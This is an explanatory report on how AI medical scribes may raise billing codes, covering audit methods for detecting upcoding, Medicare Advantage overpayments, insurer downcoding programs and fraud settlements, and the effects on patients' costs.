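The association has not estimated how much of the $942 million is due to AI, although some headlines attribute all of it to AI. Luke Chalker, who leads the association's data science, told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" and that AI tools were playing a role, according to Bot Mutiny. Spread evenly over the more than 100 million people the Blue Cross companies cover, the full amount would be less than $5 per person per year, but a patient with a high deductible could pay much more toward a single admission that moved up a tier.

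## How can an audit tell accurate coding from upcoding?

Hospitals and insurers base their arguments about AI coding mostly on insurance claims, but auditors can also check the notes, the test results and, if it still exists, the recording of the visit. The evidence they should look for depends on why the bill rose.

### Five reasons a bill can rise

A health system's average bill can rise because clinicians gave more care, because patients were sicker, or because notes now include billable work that clinicians used to leave out. It can also rise because clinicians list accurate diagnoses that didn't affect the patient's care, or because notes contain entries that the facts don't support. Several of these can happen at once, so an audit should estimate how much each contributed.

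| Reason | Treatment | Outcomes | Recording | Denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More care | More tests, drugs or procedures | Better, if the care helps | Clinicians do more than in similar earlier visits | May rise if the insurer questions the need |
| Sicker patients | More, in line with severity | Worse on average | Patients describe more serious problems | Little change |
| Capture of work that notes used to omit | No change at first | No change at first | Supports the note, and earlier recordings contain similar work | May fall as notes become more complete |
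| True diagnoses that changed nothing | No change | No change | The condition may come up, but nobody acts on it | Rise only if the insurer looks for treatment |
| Unsupported entries | No change, or needless care later | No change, or harm from needless care | Nothing supports the entry | Rise only if the insurer checks more than the note |

Extra care and sicker patients should both lead to changes in treatment. If treatment doesn't change, auditors need the chart or the recording to tell the other three explanations apart.

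Patient outcomes can help an audit rule out the possibility that diagnoses rose because patients were sicker. Suppose 100 patients have heart failure on their charts and 20 of them return to the hospital within a month. If software adds the diagnosis to 50 people who don't have it, and 2 of them return, the readmission rate falls from 20 percent to about 15 percent, though nobody's care improved. Recording real but mild cases would also lower the rate, so a falling rate is evidence against sicker patients but doesn't prove upcoding.

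Coding a disease the patient has can still be upcoding if the disease played no part in the care, so auditors need to check for both.

### Why an unchanged denial rate proves little

UCSF's denial rate didn't change when billing per visit rose, but that is reassuring only if insurers would have noticed upcoding. Suppose an insurer reads the notes for 2 percent of claims and rejects half of the unsupported claims it reads. If unsupported claims rise from 5 to 8 percent of the total, the denial rate rises by 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0003, or 3 claims in 10,000, which ordinary variation would hide.

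Reading every note wouldn't be enough to identify upcoding, because the note itself may be false. Upcoding also may not raise the denial rate. Insurers deny claims for other reasons, such as missing paperwork, and a scribe that produces more complete notes could prevent enough of those denials to offset new ones for exaggeration. If the insurer pays for a lower visit level instead of refusing the claim, the denial rate may not count it.

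A rise in denials wouldn't prove upcoding either, since the insurer may be wrong.

### Comparing the recording with the signed note

The most direct audit compares what people said with what the clinician signed. Dai and colleagues recommend doing this for a random sample of visits, to check for drift toward "chart-stuffing." One way to do it would be:

1. Choose visits at random, before anyone knows how the clinician will bill them, and keep their recordings.
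2. Have one coder set the visit level from the recording, orders and test results without seeing the note.
3. Have another coder set it from the signed note alone.
4. Where the two levels differ, find the phrase responsible and check the scribe's draft to see whether the software or the clinician wrote it.
5. Count the notes that support too high a level and those that support too low a level.

In *How accurate is the medical record?*, Weiner, Wang and colleagues used a similar method on notes that doctors wrote themselves under the old billing rules. They sent actors posing as patients to 36 physicians and secretly recorded the visits. Of the 105 notes, 21 supported a higher billing level than the recording did and 4 supported a lower one. Forty notes qualified for level 4, compared with 23 recordings.

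The notes included 181 findings that never occurred and omitted 455 that did. Although most of the errors were omissions, most of the billing errors were upward, so a simple count of errors would have misrepresented their effect on payment. Auditors also need human-written notes for comparison, because some of the exaggeration they find in AI-drafted notes may be no worse than it was before AI drafting.

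For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues recorded 180 emergency visits with nine trainee doctors. Because recordings can't capture everything, they also had observers in the room watch the physical examinations. The doctors believed the study was about how they spent their time. The recordings confirmed 38.5 percent of the body systems that the notes listed as discussed, and the observers confirmed 53.2 percent of the examinations they could check.

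Most of the unconfirmed examinations mattered little to the patient's problem. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 abdominal or genital examinations, compared with 27 of 33 ear, nose and throat examinations. This fits the earlier argument that concern for the next clinician restrains false entries only where they could affect care. Berdahl and colleagues didn't collect billing codes, so their study doesn't establish that the false entries raised any bills.

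In the earlier example of the woman with diabetes, a recording wouldn't show that her doctor silently read the eye doctor's letter. The auditors could check whether the record system logged her doctor opening it. Otherwise, they might wrongly count true entries as unsupported.

Software could compare many more recordings with notes than people can, but it may be better at finding upcoding than undercoding, because language models often overlook missing facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to *One note in three*, calls this "omission blindness." It reproduces a reviewing prompt that tells the model to consider each thing in the note that differs from the transcript. This can help catch an invented diagnosis, but a model that starts from the note's contents can easily miss facts that were left out. An insurer could then truthfully report that the software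 found far more exaggeration than omission, even if the software had missed many omissions.

### Recoding without knowing who wrote the note

Independent recoding tests whether the codes follow from the note. Auditors take notes from before and after a practice adopted AI, remove the dates and original codes, and mix the notes together. Two coders code each note without knowing whether AI was involved, and a third settles disagreements. AI-drafted notes often have a recognizable style, so the auditors should also ask the coders to guess which notes AI drafted. If the coders usually guess right, the auditors can't treat the recoding as blind.

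CMS regularly recodes Medicare claims, though not to study AI. For CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025), reviewers examined 1,040 billed office visits by established patients. The documentation supported a lower level than the clinician had billed in 120 visits and a higher level in 7. This is strong evidence that office visits are coded too high more often than too low relative to the notes.

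An audit that compares billing codes with notes is weaker evidence about what happened in the visits than about whether the codes match the notes. CMS defines upcoding as billing more than the documentation supports, so an AI scribe that falsely wrote "diabetes addressed" in every note would lower the measured upcoding rate. An audit can also miss undercoding. If a doctor adjusted a patient's diabetes treatment but never wrote it down, the low code would match the note and the reviewers would find nothing wrong.

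Hospital results are more balanced. For ordinary hospital admissions, CMS projects $436 million in overpayments from upcoding and $467 million in underpayments of all kinds. These figures don't refute insurers' complaints about hospital coding, because those complaints concern commercial claims and often involve diagnoses that do appear in the notes.

Coders and auditors also disagree with one another. In *Assessing the reliability of pediatric emergency medicine billing code assignment*, a physician and a billing auditor chose the same code for 68.7 percent of 150 emergency charts. Agreement on hospital diagnoses depends on the disease. *Do coder characteristics influence validity of ICD-10 hospital discharge data?* compared the original codes with a second review of the charts. Agreement was perfect for HIV among some groups of coders, but no better than chance for anemia from blood loss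 at the less specialized hospitals. Both conditions were rare in the sample, which makes extreme results more likely, but one would expect a difference because HIV has a definitive test and anemia from blood loss takes more judgment.

### Checking the diagnosis and what anyone did about it

To find out whether a patient had the disease, clinicians have to apply medical criteria to the chart. They should write the criteria down before they see any cases, so that they can't adjust them to get the answer they want. Stage 3a chronic kidney disease is fairly easy to check because the diagnosis can rest on two blood tests. For anemia after childbirth, the clinicians would have to choose a hemoglobin cutoff and decide how far hemoglobin must have fallen from its level before delivery. To check the billing rule as well, they would have to decide what counts as more than routine care.

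Auditors should also review patients who have similar test results but no code. The Blue Cross plan that audited anemia in mothers reported only on patients who had the code, and an audit like that can find upcoding but never undercoding.

The reviewers' strictness can affect an audit's results more than the notes do, as Fox and colleagues found with their AI reviewers. An audit is much harder to dismiss if the auditors publish their criteria and report results under both a stricter and a looser version.

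Health systems and insurers can't have clinicians read every chart, but they can monitor every claim for codes without treatment. For anemia, they could list the reasonable responses, including mild ones such as iron or an extra blood test, and count each month how many patients coded with it received at least one. Suppose a hospital goes from 100 anemia cases, 80 of them treated, to 200 cases, 90 of them treated. It added 100 diagnoses but only 10 treated patients, so reviewers should read the new charts. Many claims leave out cheap treatments such as iron tablets, so the hospital's medication records would give a better count.

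This monitoring works less well once hospitals know about it. A hospital could order iron for every mother with the code, which would make the figures look better and give some women tablets they don't need.

### What the software suggested

A coding tool can log each suggestion, the evidence it displayed, its effect on payment and whether the clinician accepted it. Auditors can use the log to trace where an unsupported diagnosis came from, which they usually can't do from the signed note, and to see how closely clinicians checked the suggestions. If a doctor accepts 98 percent of suggestions within two seconds of seeing them, the doctor's signature is weak evidence that the suggestions are correct.

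Auditors should compare suggestions that would raise payment with those that would lower it. Suppose a tool makes 950 suggestions to add a billable diagnosis and 50 to remove one. The imbalance alone doesn't prove bias, because clinicians may leave out far more than they exaggerate. The auditors would need to check a random sample of both kinds against the charts, including rejected suggestions, since a doctor in a hurry may dismiss a correct one.

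Logs often last longer than the material needed to interpret them. Insight Health's *Data retention in Aura AI Scribe* says customers can set notes to disappear from the scribe after 30, 60 or 90 days, while the company keeps audit data without patient information for six years. That data might show when someone signed a note, but not whether the diagnosis in it was right.

James Flynn, a lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, says that prompts and confidence scores may be useful for audits even if they don't belong beside the clinician's note. But he warns that keeping too much creates risk in a lawsuit. A separate log with a fixed deletion date would keep this material out of the notes the next doctor reads.

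### Changing only the insurer

A payer-swap test would check whether a scribe's notes change with the patient's insurance. Testers would run the same transcript through the software twice, changing only the insurer or payment model. If the woman with diabetes has "mildly reduced kidney function" in the note for original Medicare, she should not have "stage 3a chronic kidney disease" in the note for a Medicare Advantage plan. Her codes might legitimately differ because insurers have different billing rules, but the description of her health should stay the same.

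No one seems to have published such a test on AI-drafted notes, so this is a proposal. The most similar study is *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), which tested how models judge the urgency of patients' need for care. It added a single phrase to otherwise identical case descriptions, for instance that the patient was uninsured, and checked whether the models' decisions changed.

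Two drafts of the same visit can differ by chance, so testers can't just compare one with the other. They also need to know how much an irrelevant edit changes the notes. *Compared to What?* (2026) re-examined an earlier test of how models respond to a patient's gender, using 100 medical case descriptions. Changing the gender had no more effect than rewording a similar amount of text. Without that comparison, a tester could mistake general sensitivity to wording for bias.

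A payer-swap test could therefore run like this:

1. Collect 200 transcripts of simulated visits, including many close to the line between 99213 and 99214.
2. Produce ten drafts of each with original Medicare as the insurer and ten with a Medicare Advantage plan, keeping the template, chart and settings the same.
3. Produce another set after changing something irrelevant of about the same length, such as the name of the building.
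4. Have coders who can't see the insurer list each draft's diagnoses, its words of certainty and the visit level it supports.
5. Compare the effect of the insurer with the effect of the irrelevant change.

Suppose chronic kidney disease appears in 31 percent of the original Medicare drafts and 46 percent of the Medicare Advantage drafts, while changing the building changes the figure by only 2 points. It would be hard to explain the 15-point gap by anything other than the insurer. Testers could then repeat the comparison with a commercial plan that pays by the visit and with a practice that gets a fixed sum per patient.

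The test has to cover the whole product, with the settings a real clinic would use, because a health system could assign a more detailed template to Medicare Advantage patients and a test of the language model alone would miss that. Simulated visits avoid most of the privacy problem, but the vendor or a customer would have to give the testers access to the product.

Passing this test would not prove that a tool is accurate, because software that exaggerates equally for everyone would pass. The test can therefore only supplement a comparison with recordings.

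### How many notes do auditors have to check?

Suppose that 5 percent of a health system's high-level visits lacked support before it adopted a scribe, and that the true figure afterward is 8 percent. Auditors want an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, and they accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a change when there was none. With *p*₁ as the earlier rate and *p*₂ as the later one, the standard approximation for the number of notes from each period is:

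*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The accepted risk of a false alarm determines the 1.96, and the desired chance of detection determines the 0.84. Here the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1211 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,060 notes from each period and 2,120 in all. CMS reviewed 450 claims for code 99214 in its 2025 data. An audit with that many notes from each period would detect this rise only about 45 percent of the time.

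The formula also assumes that the notes are independent. If some doctors exaggerate much more than others, auditors learn less from each additional note by the same doctor. If they take 20 notes from each doctor, and notes by the same doctor have a modest correlation of 0.05, they would need 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many notes, or about 2,070 from each period. It is usually better to sample more doctors and take fewer notes from each.

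So far this assumes that the auditors are always right. Suppose instead that they catch 90 percent of unsupported visits and wrongly flag 5 percent of supported ones. If the true rate is *p*, then:

share flagged = 0.90 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*)

When the true rate is 5 percent, the auditors flag 9.25 percent of visits, and slightly more than half of those flags are wrong. When the true rate is 8 percent, they flag 11.8 percent. They therefore measure a rise of 2.55 percentage points instead of the true 3. Because the measured rise is smaller and the wrong flags add noise, they now need about 2,270 notes from each period.

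Requiring two auditors to agree before a visit counts as unsupported would help. If their mistakes were independent, they would catch 81 percent of unsupported visits and wrongly flag only 0.25 percent of the others. Under that assumption, auditing about 1,400 notes per period would be enough. But auditors who learned from the same manual will often make the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller.

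Reviewing more notes doesn't correct for a change in the auditors' standard. Suppose the true rate stays at 5 percent, but auditors grow suspicious of AI and begin wrongly flagging 8 percent of supported visits instead of 5 percent. The share they flag rises from 9.25 to 12.1 percent, a bigger increase than the real one would have produced. A larger sample would make them more confident in the mistaken conclusion that the true rate had risen. Mixing old and new notes in one blind batch protects against this error. Adding some notes whose correct level an expert panel has already agreed on would let the auditors measure their own error rates and adjust for them.

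### Recordings that are gone before the audit

Health systems often delete the recording of a visit long before anyone questions the bill. UCSF Health deletes its recordings within 30 days. According to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*, UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days and Microsoft's Dragon Copilot stores them for up to 90. EverHealth, a software company, says in its guide for practices that it deletes the audio as soon as the clinician finalizes the note. If UCSF followed its current policy during the study of its physicians' billing, nobody can now check whether the additional billing matched what happened in those visits.

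Vendors and clinics delete recordings by choice, since the technology doesn't require it. Commure keeps recordings and transcripts for six years under its *Data retention policy*. Jane's *AI Scribe* lets each clinic keep recordings indefinitely or delete them, either as soon as the draft is ready or after a set number of days.

According to *Med Op-Ed*, Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan argue in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that concern about malpractice suits leads institutions to routinely destroy transcripts, making it harder for researchers to check AI scribes' accuracy. *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a summary of the article by the patient group IPCSG, adds that many institutions never receive the audio from the scribe company.

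The privacy case for deletion is strong, though. A patient may mention an affair, a crime or a violent partner, and a careful clinician would leave much of this out of the note. A recording includes all of it, in the patient's voice and sometimes a relative's, and a hacker or an opposing lawyer might get it. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of AI, points out that transcripts are sensitive too, so deleting only the audio doesn't solve this. Patients who know that a clinic will keep every word for years may also tell their doctors less.

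Patients have often agreed to a narrower use of their recordings, too. UCSF tells them that it uses recordings only to write their notes. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* suggests telling patients that the clinician will delete the recording after checking the note. A clinic that makes either promise can't later use the recordings for a billing audit without asking patients again.

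But auditors don't need every recording. Suppose clinicians use a scribe for 100,000 visits in six months and bill half of them at a high level. The basic calculation above requires 1,060 high-level visits, so the health system would have to select about 2,120 recordings, or 2 percent of the total, which is roughly 80 a week. It could delete the rest as usual. With enough auditors, it could finish each comparison within 30 days, then delete the audio and keep only the result. It would need to keep a recording longer only if a clinician disputed the auditors' decision.

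The audit would have to select visits at random and hide the selection from clinicians until they signed the note, or they might take more care with visits they knew would be checked. The health system would also need recordings from before it adopted the scribe, or from clinicians who don't use one, and it would have to ask those patients for permission to record solely for the audit. A health system that has already switched every clinic to a scribe and deleted its early recordings can still measure how accurate its notes are now, but it can't find out what its visits were like before.

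## What do insurers gain or lose, and how do they respond?

An insurer could pay for audits like these, but whether it wants to find exaggerated diagnoses depends on the contract. Many insurers sell both commercial and Medicare Advantage plans.

| Contract | If the visit level rises | If the note adds a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial plan, doctor earns a fee per visit | The insurer pays more | Little direct effect, unless it supports a higher visit level |
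| Large employer that covers its own workers' claims | The employer pays more | The same |
| Medicare Advantage, doctor earns a fee per visit | The plan pays more | The plan's income can rise the next year |
| Medicare Advantage, doctor gets a share of the plan's income | Little direct effect | Both the plan and the doctor can gain |

A Medicare Advantage plan can benefit twice from one claim, because the visit level and the diagnoses are separate entries. It can lower the visit level from 99214 to 99213 and still report the patient's diabetes to the government. With the round numbers used earlier, it would save about $40 on the visit and collect $2,400 for the diagnosis.

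### How much Medicare overpays private plans

The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, estimates in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that the government will pay Medicare Advantage plans $76 billion, or 14 percent, more in 2026 than it would spend on the same people in original Medicare.

MedPAC attributes $57 billion of the $76 billion difference to favorable selection, which means that the plans attract people who need less care than others with the same risk score. Coding intensity accounts for $22 billion. Without either effect, the plans would cost about $3 billion less than original Medicare (57 + 22 − 3 = 76).

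The $22 billion remains after CMS corrects for coding. The law requires CMS to reduce Medicare Advantage risk scores by at least 5.9 percent, because these plans record more diagnoses than doctors in original Medicare do. CMS can make a larger reduction but never has. MedPAC projects that without the reduction, the 2026 scores would be about 10 percent higher than those of similar people in original Medicare. The reduction leaves them about 4 percent higher (1.10 × 0.941 = 1.035).

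The reduction is 5.9 percent for every plan, however intensively it codes. A plan that codes as original Medicare does loses the full 5.9 percent, while one that codes 20 percent more intensively still gains 13 percent. In 2024, eight insurers averaged more than 20 percent above original Medicare's coding level, while 16 percent of members were in plans that coded too little to offset the reduction. Plans that code aggressively can spend the extra money on benefits that attract members. According to HMP Global Learning Network, MedPAC commissioner Scott Sarran said this creates "irresistible incentives to play the game."

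Even an accurate diagnosis can lead to overpayment, so MedPAC's estimate doesn't measure fraud. CMS bases each condition's weight on what patients with that diagnosis cost in original Medicare. If doctors there record kidney disease mainly when it causes trouble, the weight reflects expensive cases. If those patients cost an extra $2,000 a year, a plan that searches every chart and correctly records mild cases costing an extra $500 gains $1,500 from each one.

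The insurance industry disputes the size of the gap. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites a CMS analysis that puts the difference in coding intensity at only 1.5 to 2 percent. Scholars at the USC Schaeffer Center defend MedPAC's work against what they describe as an industry campaign to discredit it.

Hospitals have the opposite incentive and quote a higher number. The American Hospital Association says "upcoding" contributed to $40 billion in overpayments, a figure from MedPAC's 2025 estimate. MedPAC's newer estimate is lower, mainly because CMS finished phasing in a risk model that gives plans less credit for extra coding.

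### Three cases against insurers

In March 2026, Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to resolve allegations about diagnoses it reported for Medicare Advantage members. According to the Justice Department's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, Aetna paid coders to review members' charts for the 2015 payment year. It allegedly used the results to add diagnoses but ignored results that did not support diagnoses it had already reported.

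The government also alleged that Aetna submitted, or failed to withdraw, diagnosis codes for morbid obesity for members whose recorded body mass index didn't fit the diagnosis. These allegations covered payment years 2018 to 2023 and came from a lawsuit brought by a former Aetna coding auditor. Software could easily catch such errors by comparing the code with the body mass index in the chart, if the insurer chose to use it that way.

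Affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which runs health plans and works with its own medical groups, settled False Claims Act allegations for $556 million in January 2026. The Justice Department's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes how, from 2009 to 2018, Kaiser allegedly searched patients' histories for unreported conditions and urged doctors to add them to the notes of past visits. Doctors were allegedly asked to do this often months, and sometimes more than a year, after the visit. Many of the added diagnoses allegedly had nothing to do with the visit, although Medicare's rules require that a diagnosis affect the patient's care at that visit.

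Kaiser also allegedly set targets for individual doctors and linked bonuses to those targets. KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement* reports that the company added roughly half a million diagnoses in this way. An AI tool that suggests old conditions before or during a visit could have much the same effect without a late addition to the note, which would make the practice harder to spot.

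Neither settlement established liability or concerned ambient scribes, but the Justice Department's accounts show how an insurer that profits from diagnoses can try to influence what goes into the clinical note.

Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare on May 29, 2026, over a different kind of payment (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Sues United Healthcare for Defrauding MassHealth Out of $100 Million*, 2026). The case concerns a plan for older people on Medicaid, in which the state pays more for members at a higher level of care. The company allegedly reported depression or anxiety in people who had no such diagnosis or treatment, and a need for daily nursing in people who mostly didn't need or receive it. It also allegedly encouraged its field nurses to record members as sicker or less able than they were.

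The state estimates that it lost at least $100 million. UnitedHealthcare calls the suit "meritless" and says it misdescribes the program, according to GBH (2026). The disputed records are nurses' home assessments, so the case provides little evidence about doctors' notes, but the alleged incentive is the same.

### What Medicare has changed

Under CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), a diagnosis that a plan finds by reviewing charts won't count toward 2027 risk scores unless the plan links it to a particular visit. CMS made an exception for members who switch insurers. CMS also won't count diagnoses from audio-only visits.

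CMS expects the chart-review rule to reduce payments by 1.53 percent. But it also expects coding practices and changes in membership to raise risk scores by 2.5 percent in 2027, which would more than cancel the saving. *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*, from Becker's Payer Issues, reports that the 5.9 percent reduction stays the same.

The new rule may make ambient scribes more valuable to plans. A plan no longer gains when a reviewer finds kidney disease in an old chart but can't link it to a visit, but the disease does count toward its payment if a scribe prompts the doctor to discuss and record it at the next visit.

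Insurers also lobbied against a broader CMS proposal to update the risk model with newer data on diagnoses and costs. Under the proposal, payments would have risen by only 0.09 percent on average, before the expected growth in risk scores. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments as CMS Backs Off* (2026) describes an industry campaign that included thousands of identical letters. CMS kept the old model, and the increase became 2.48 percent. KFF puts the total increase for 2027, including growth in risk scores, at about $26 billion.

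### How insurers reduce doctors' codes

Insurers that pay by the visit have responded to higher coding by downcoding claims. The best-documented program is Cigna's, which began on October 1, 2025. It covers level 4 and 5 office visits and consultations and targets doctors who bill these levels more often than their peers. Cantrell (2025), in *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*, says Cigna looks at the main diagnosis and other information on the claim, and gives earache and sore throat as examples of diagnoses that don't suggest a complex visit. Dai and colleagues report that the program lowers the code by one level.

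Cigna expected its downcoding program to leave almost 99 percent of the clinicians in its network unaffected, including more than 97 percent of those who bill level 4 and 5 visits. A doctor with five or more reduced claims can ask for an exemption. Cigna then reads a sample of notes and grants the exemption if at least 80 percent of the reduced claims were billed correctly. Pierce reports in *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy* that doctors had to fax in their appeals when the program began.

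That threshold is high. Suppose Cigna reduces 100 of a doctor's claims by $40 each, and 75 of the reductions are mistakes. Cigna would recover $1,000 in overpayments and withhold $3,000 it owed, but the doctor still wouldn't qualify for an exemption.

Cigna paused the program for some California plans while the state reviewed it. In March 2026, Maryland fined the company $80,000 and ordered it to stop automatic downcoding there (Becker's ASC Review, *The payer moves quietly cutting reimbursements*). According to the order (Maryland Insurance Administration, 2026), Cigna paid the lower amount first and considered further documentation only if the doctor appealed.

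The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Bulletin 26-9* (2026) then reminded all insurers in the state that they can't lower a code before getting the information to justify it. Cigna said it would continue "limited reviews of certain claims" in line with Maryland law, according to The Baltimore Sun's *Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause*. The regulator had also investigated Maryland's four other largest health insurers and didn't find them downcoding.

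Other insurers have started, delayed or dropped similar policies. The table is based on Becker's ASC Review and on *How 3 insurers are trying to tighten E/M billing oversight* from Becker's Payer Issues.

| Insurer | Policy | Position reported in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aetna | Lowers some level 4 and 5 visits after an automated review | Expanded from 12 states to all its commercial states except Louisiana, with Medicare Advantage planned |
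| Anthem Blue Cross of California | Compares a doctor's visit levels with those of peers who have similar patients | Delayed until June 1, 2026, pending state review |
| Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts | Reviews doctors who consistently bill the highest levels | In effect since November 2025 |
| Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan | Halves payment for some office visits on the same day as a procedure | Narrowed to minor procedures and due to start May 1, 2026 |
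| Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Carolina | Would have cut payment for some visits on the same day as a minor procedure | Withdrawn in 2024, less than two months after the announcement |

Humana and Molina have also lowered codes for some office visits, according to NBC reporting cited by JUCM, an urgent care journal.

Aetna can also avoid arguing about whether a short hospital stay was necessary. *Payer reimbursement policies making headlines*, from Becker's Payer Issues, describes a Medicare policy under which Aetna approves urgent stays of one to four midnights without a review, but pays a lower rate unless the stay meets Aetna's own criteria. Jefferson Health, a Pennsylvania health system, sued in April 2026, alleging that the policy violates Medicare's rules and Jefferson's contracts with Aetna.

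Lawmakers in Missouri and Indiana also introduced bills in 2026 to restrict AI-enabled downcoding (HB 1944 and SB 173), PHTI reports. Virginia's legislature sent the governor a bill, SB 164, that would keep AI out of downcoding disputes, according to AAOS Now's *Do you know your state's approach to downcoding?* (2026). The Virginia bill would also require insurers to consider the patient data on the claim before lowering a code. If that means only the data on the claim form, a program that screens by diagnosis might already comply. It is unclear whether any of the three bills became law.

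### Can an insurer judge a visit without reading the note?

The American Hospital Association objects that insurers cut payments automatically without reading the medical record. It says insurers "want it both ways" because they call their members sicker when doing so raises insurers' income and healthier when insurers pay hospitals.

The first objection is sound because the main diagnosis is only part of the evidence for a visit level. A patient who comes in with an earache may also need a change to their diabetes treatment. If the claim lists the earache first, an insurer that relies too heavily on the main diagnosis could wrongly lower the code.

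But insurers have good reason to suspect that some visits are coded too high. In the CMS review described earlier, 11.5 percent of Medicare office visits were coded higher than the notes supported. If an insurer's claims were similar, lowering the codes on randomly chosen visits would be wrong almost nine times out of ten. To be right more often than wrong, the insurer would have to pick claims that were more than four times as likely as average to be coded too high. Targeting doctors whose coding is unusual may achieve that, but insurers would have to publish an audit of the codes they lowered to show it.

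The hospitals also point out that insurers often reverse their reductions on appeal. That is weaker evidence, because doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win. Many never appeal. Hardy (2026), in *Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?*, puts the loss at $15 to $75 per claim and says an appeal often costs more than it could recover. If an appeal takes $50 of staff time, a practice that is certain to win back $40 would still lose $10 by appealing. When the practice doesn't appeal, the insurer keeps money it owes, and the low appeal rate makes its program look accurate.

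Some practices don't notice the reductions. Hardy says some insurers record them as ordinary contractual adjustments, so a practice can find them only by comparing every payment with the price it expected.

The complaint that insurers want it both ways fairly describes their incentives, but it doesn't show that either set of codes is wrong. An insurer's members can be sicker than average while some doctors still bill too much for seeing them. An insurer would have a harder time defending itself if it accepted a diagnosis for its own payment but rejected the same diagnosis for the same patient when a hospital billed for it.

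### How adopting a scribe can leave every clinic worse off

Dai and colleagues predict that insurers will eventually offset higher coding with lower prices. Suppose three clinics each have 10,000 visits a year, all paid by one insurer. Half the visits are billed under code 99213 at $95 and half under code 99214 at $135, so each clinic receives $1,150,000 a year.

Clinics A and B each buy scribes for $20,000 a year. Their share of 99214s rises to 60 percent, which brings each of them another $40,000. Clinic C changes nothing. The insurer wants to spend no more than before, so it cuts all its prices:

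price cut = 1 − (old total ÷ new total) = 1 − (3,450,000 ÷ 3,530,000) = 2.3 percent

| Income after paying for the scribe | Clinics A and B, each | Clinic C |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone adopts | $1,150,000 | $1,150,000 |
| A and B adopt | $1,170,000 | $1,150,000 |
| The insurer cuts prices | $1,143,000 | $1,124,000 |
| C adopts too, and the insurer cuts prices again | $1,130,000 | $1,130,000 |

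After the first price cut, Clinic C has lost about $26,000 without changing anything. Clinics A and B are also slightly worse off than when they started. Together, the three clinics have lost $40,000, the same amount the scribe vendor earned.

Clinic C can now gain about $6,000 by adopting a scribe, even though the insurer will cut prices again. With these numbers, each clinic does better by adopting, whatever the others do. But once all three have adopted, each is $20,000 worse off than if none had.

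The example leaves out the main reason clinicians like scribes, which is that they reduce paperwork and improve notes. Clinics A and B might be willing to pay $7,000 a year for those benefits. If their extra 99214 claims were accurate, the insurer had been underpaying them. Real insurers are unlikely to adjust prices so exactly, and PHTI says the effect of insurers' payment cuts so far is unknown.

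Targeted downcoding could spare Clinic C, since its coding didn't rise. But a program that compares doctors with their peers becomes less useful as adoption spreads. If every clinic moves from 50 to 60 percent, none stands out, and the insurer has more reason to cut prices for everyone.

PHTI warns that providers without AI scribes are disproportionately small, rural and independent. The federal data it cites cover hospitals' use of predictive AI, so they are only indirect evidence about which clinics lack scribes. Dai and colleagues expect large systems to benefit most because they have the staff to tune the software and defend their coding.

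### Who pays in the end

How much more a patient pays for a higher visit code depends on their coverage. The woman in the earlier example owed $8 of the $40 difference between 99213 and 99214, but a patient who hasn't met their deductible may owe all of it. A patient with a flat copayment owes nothing extra that day. If an insurer lowers the code, the patient's share should fall, so downcoding can help the patient even when it is unfair to the doctor.

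Higher coding also feeds into premiums. DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) reports that the consulting firm PwC expects the cost of treating people in employer plans to rise 9 percent in 2027, the fastest growth in 17 years. PwC surveyed actuaries at 27 health plans, and nearly 70 percent of them ranked AI documentation and coding tools among their top three cost drivers. About a fifth ranked them first.

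PwC ranked causes by how far they departed from past trends, so the ranking doesn't mean AI accounts for most of the 9 percent. Labor, supplies and greater use of care still add more in dollars. The actuaries also work for insurers. But their expectations matter even if they are wrong, because insurers partly base next year's premiums on such forecasts.

An insurer that saves money by downcoding won't necessarily lower premiums. Suhas Gondi, a physician quoted in Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026), argues that savings from AI become profit unless companies face real competition. His argument also applies to a health system that uses a scribe to cut costs.

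Beneficiaries and taxpayers share the cost of the extra payments to Medicare Advantage plans. MedPAC estimates that the $76 billion in extra payments raises premiums for Part B, which covers doctors' services, by about $11 billion in 2026, or $175 per person. If coding accounts for the same share of the premium increase as it does of the extra payments, it adds about $50 of that $175. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *New Data Suggests MA Overpayments of $1.2 Trillion Over the Next Decade* projects that coding will add $90 billion to premiums over ten years.

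Some of the money goes to plan members as benefits. Medicare pays the plans an average of $2,660 per member in 2026 to fund extras such as dental care and lower charges. People in original Medicare also pay the higher premium but don't get these extras.

### Proposals to change how insurers pay

Participants at PHTI's workshop generally favored lowering prices. One health plan representative said costs "will explode unless we bring prices down." PHTI suggests that insurers consider adjusting what they pay for level 4 and 5 visits at practices whose coding suddenly rises, and for DRGs where coding has become more intensive.

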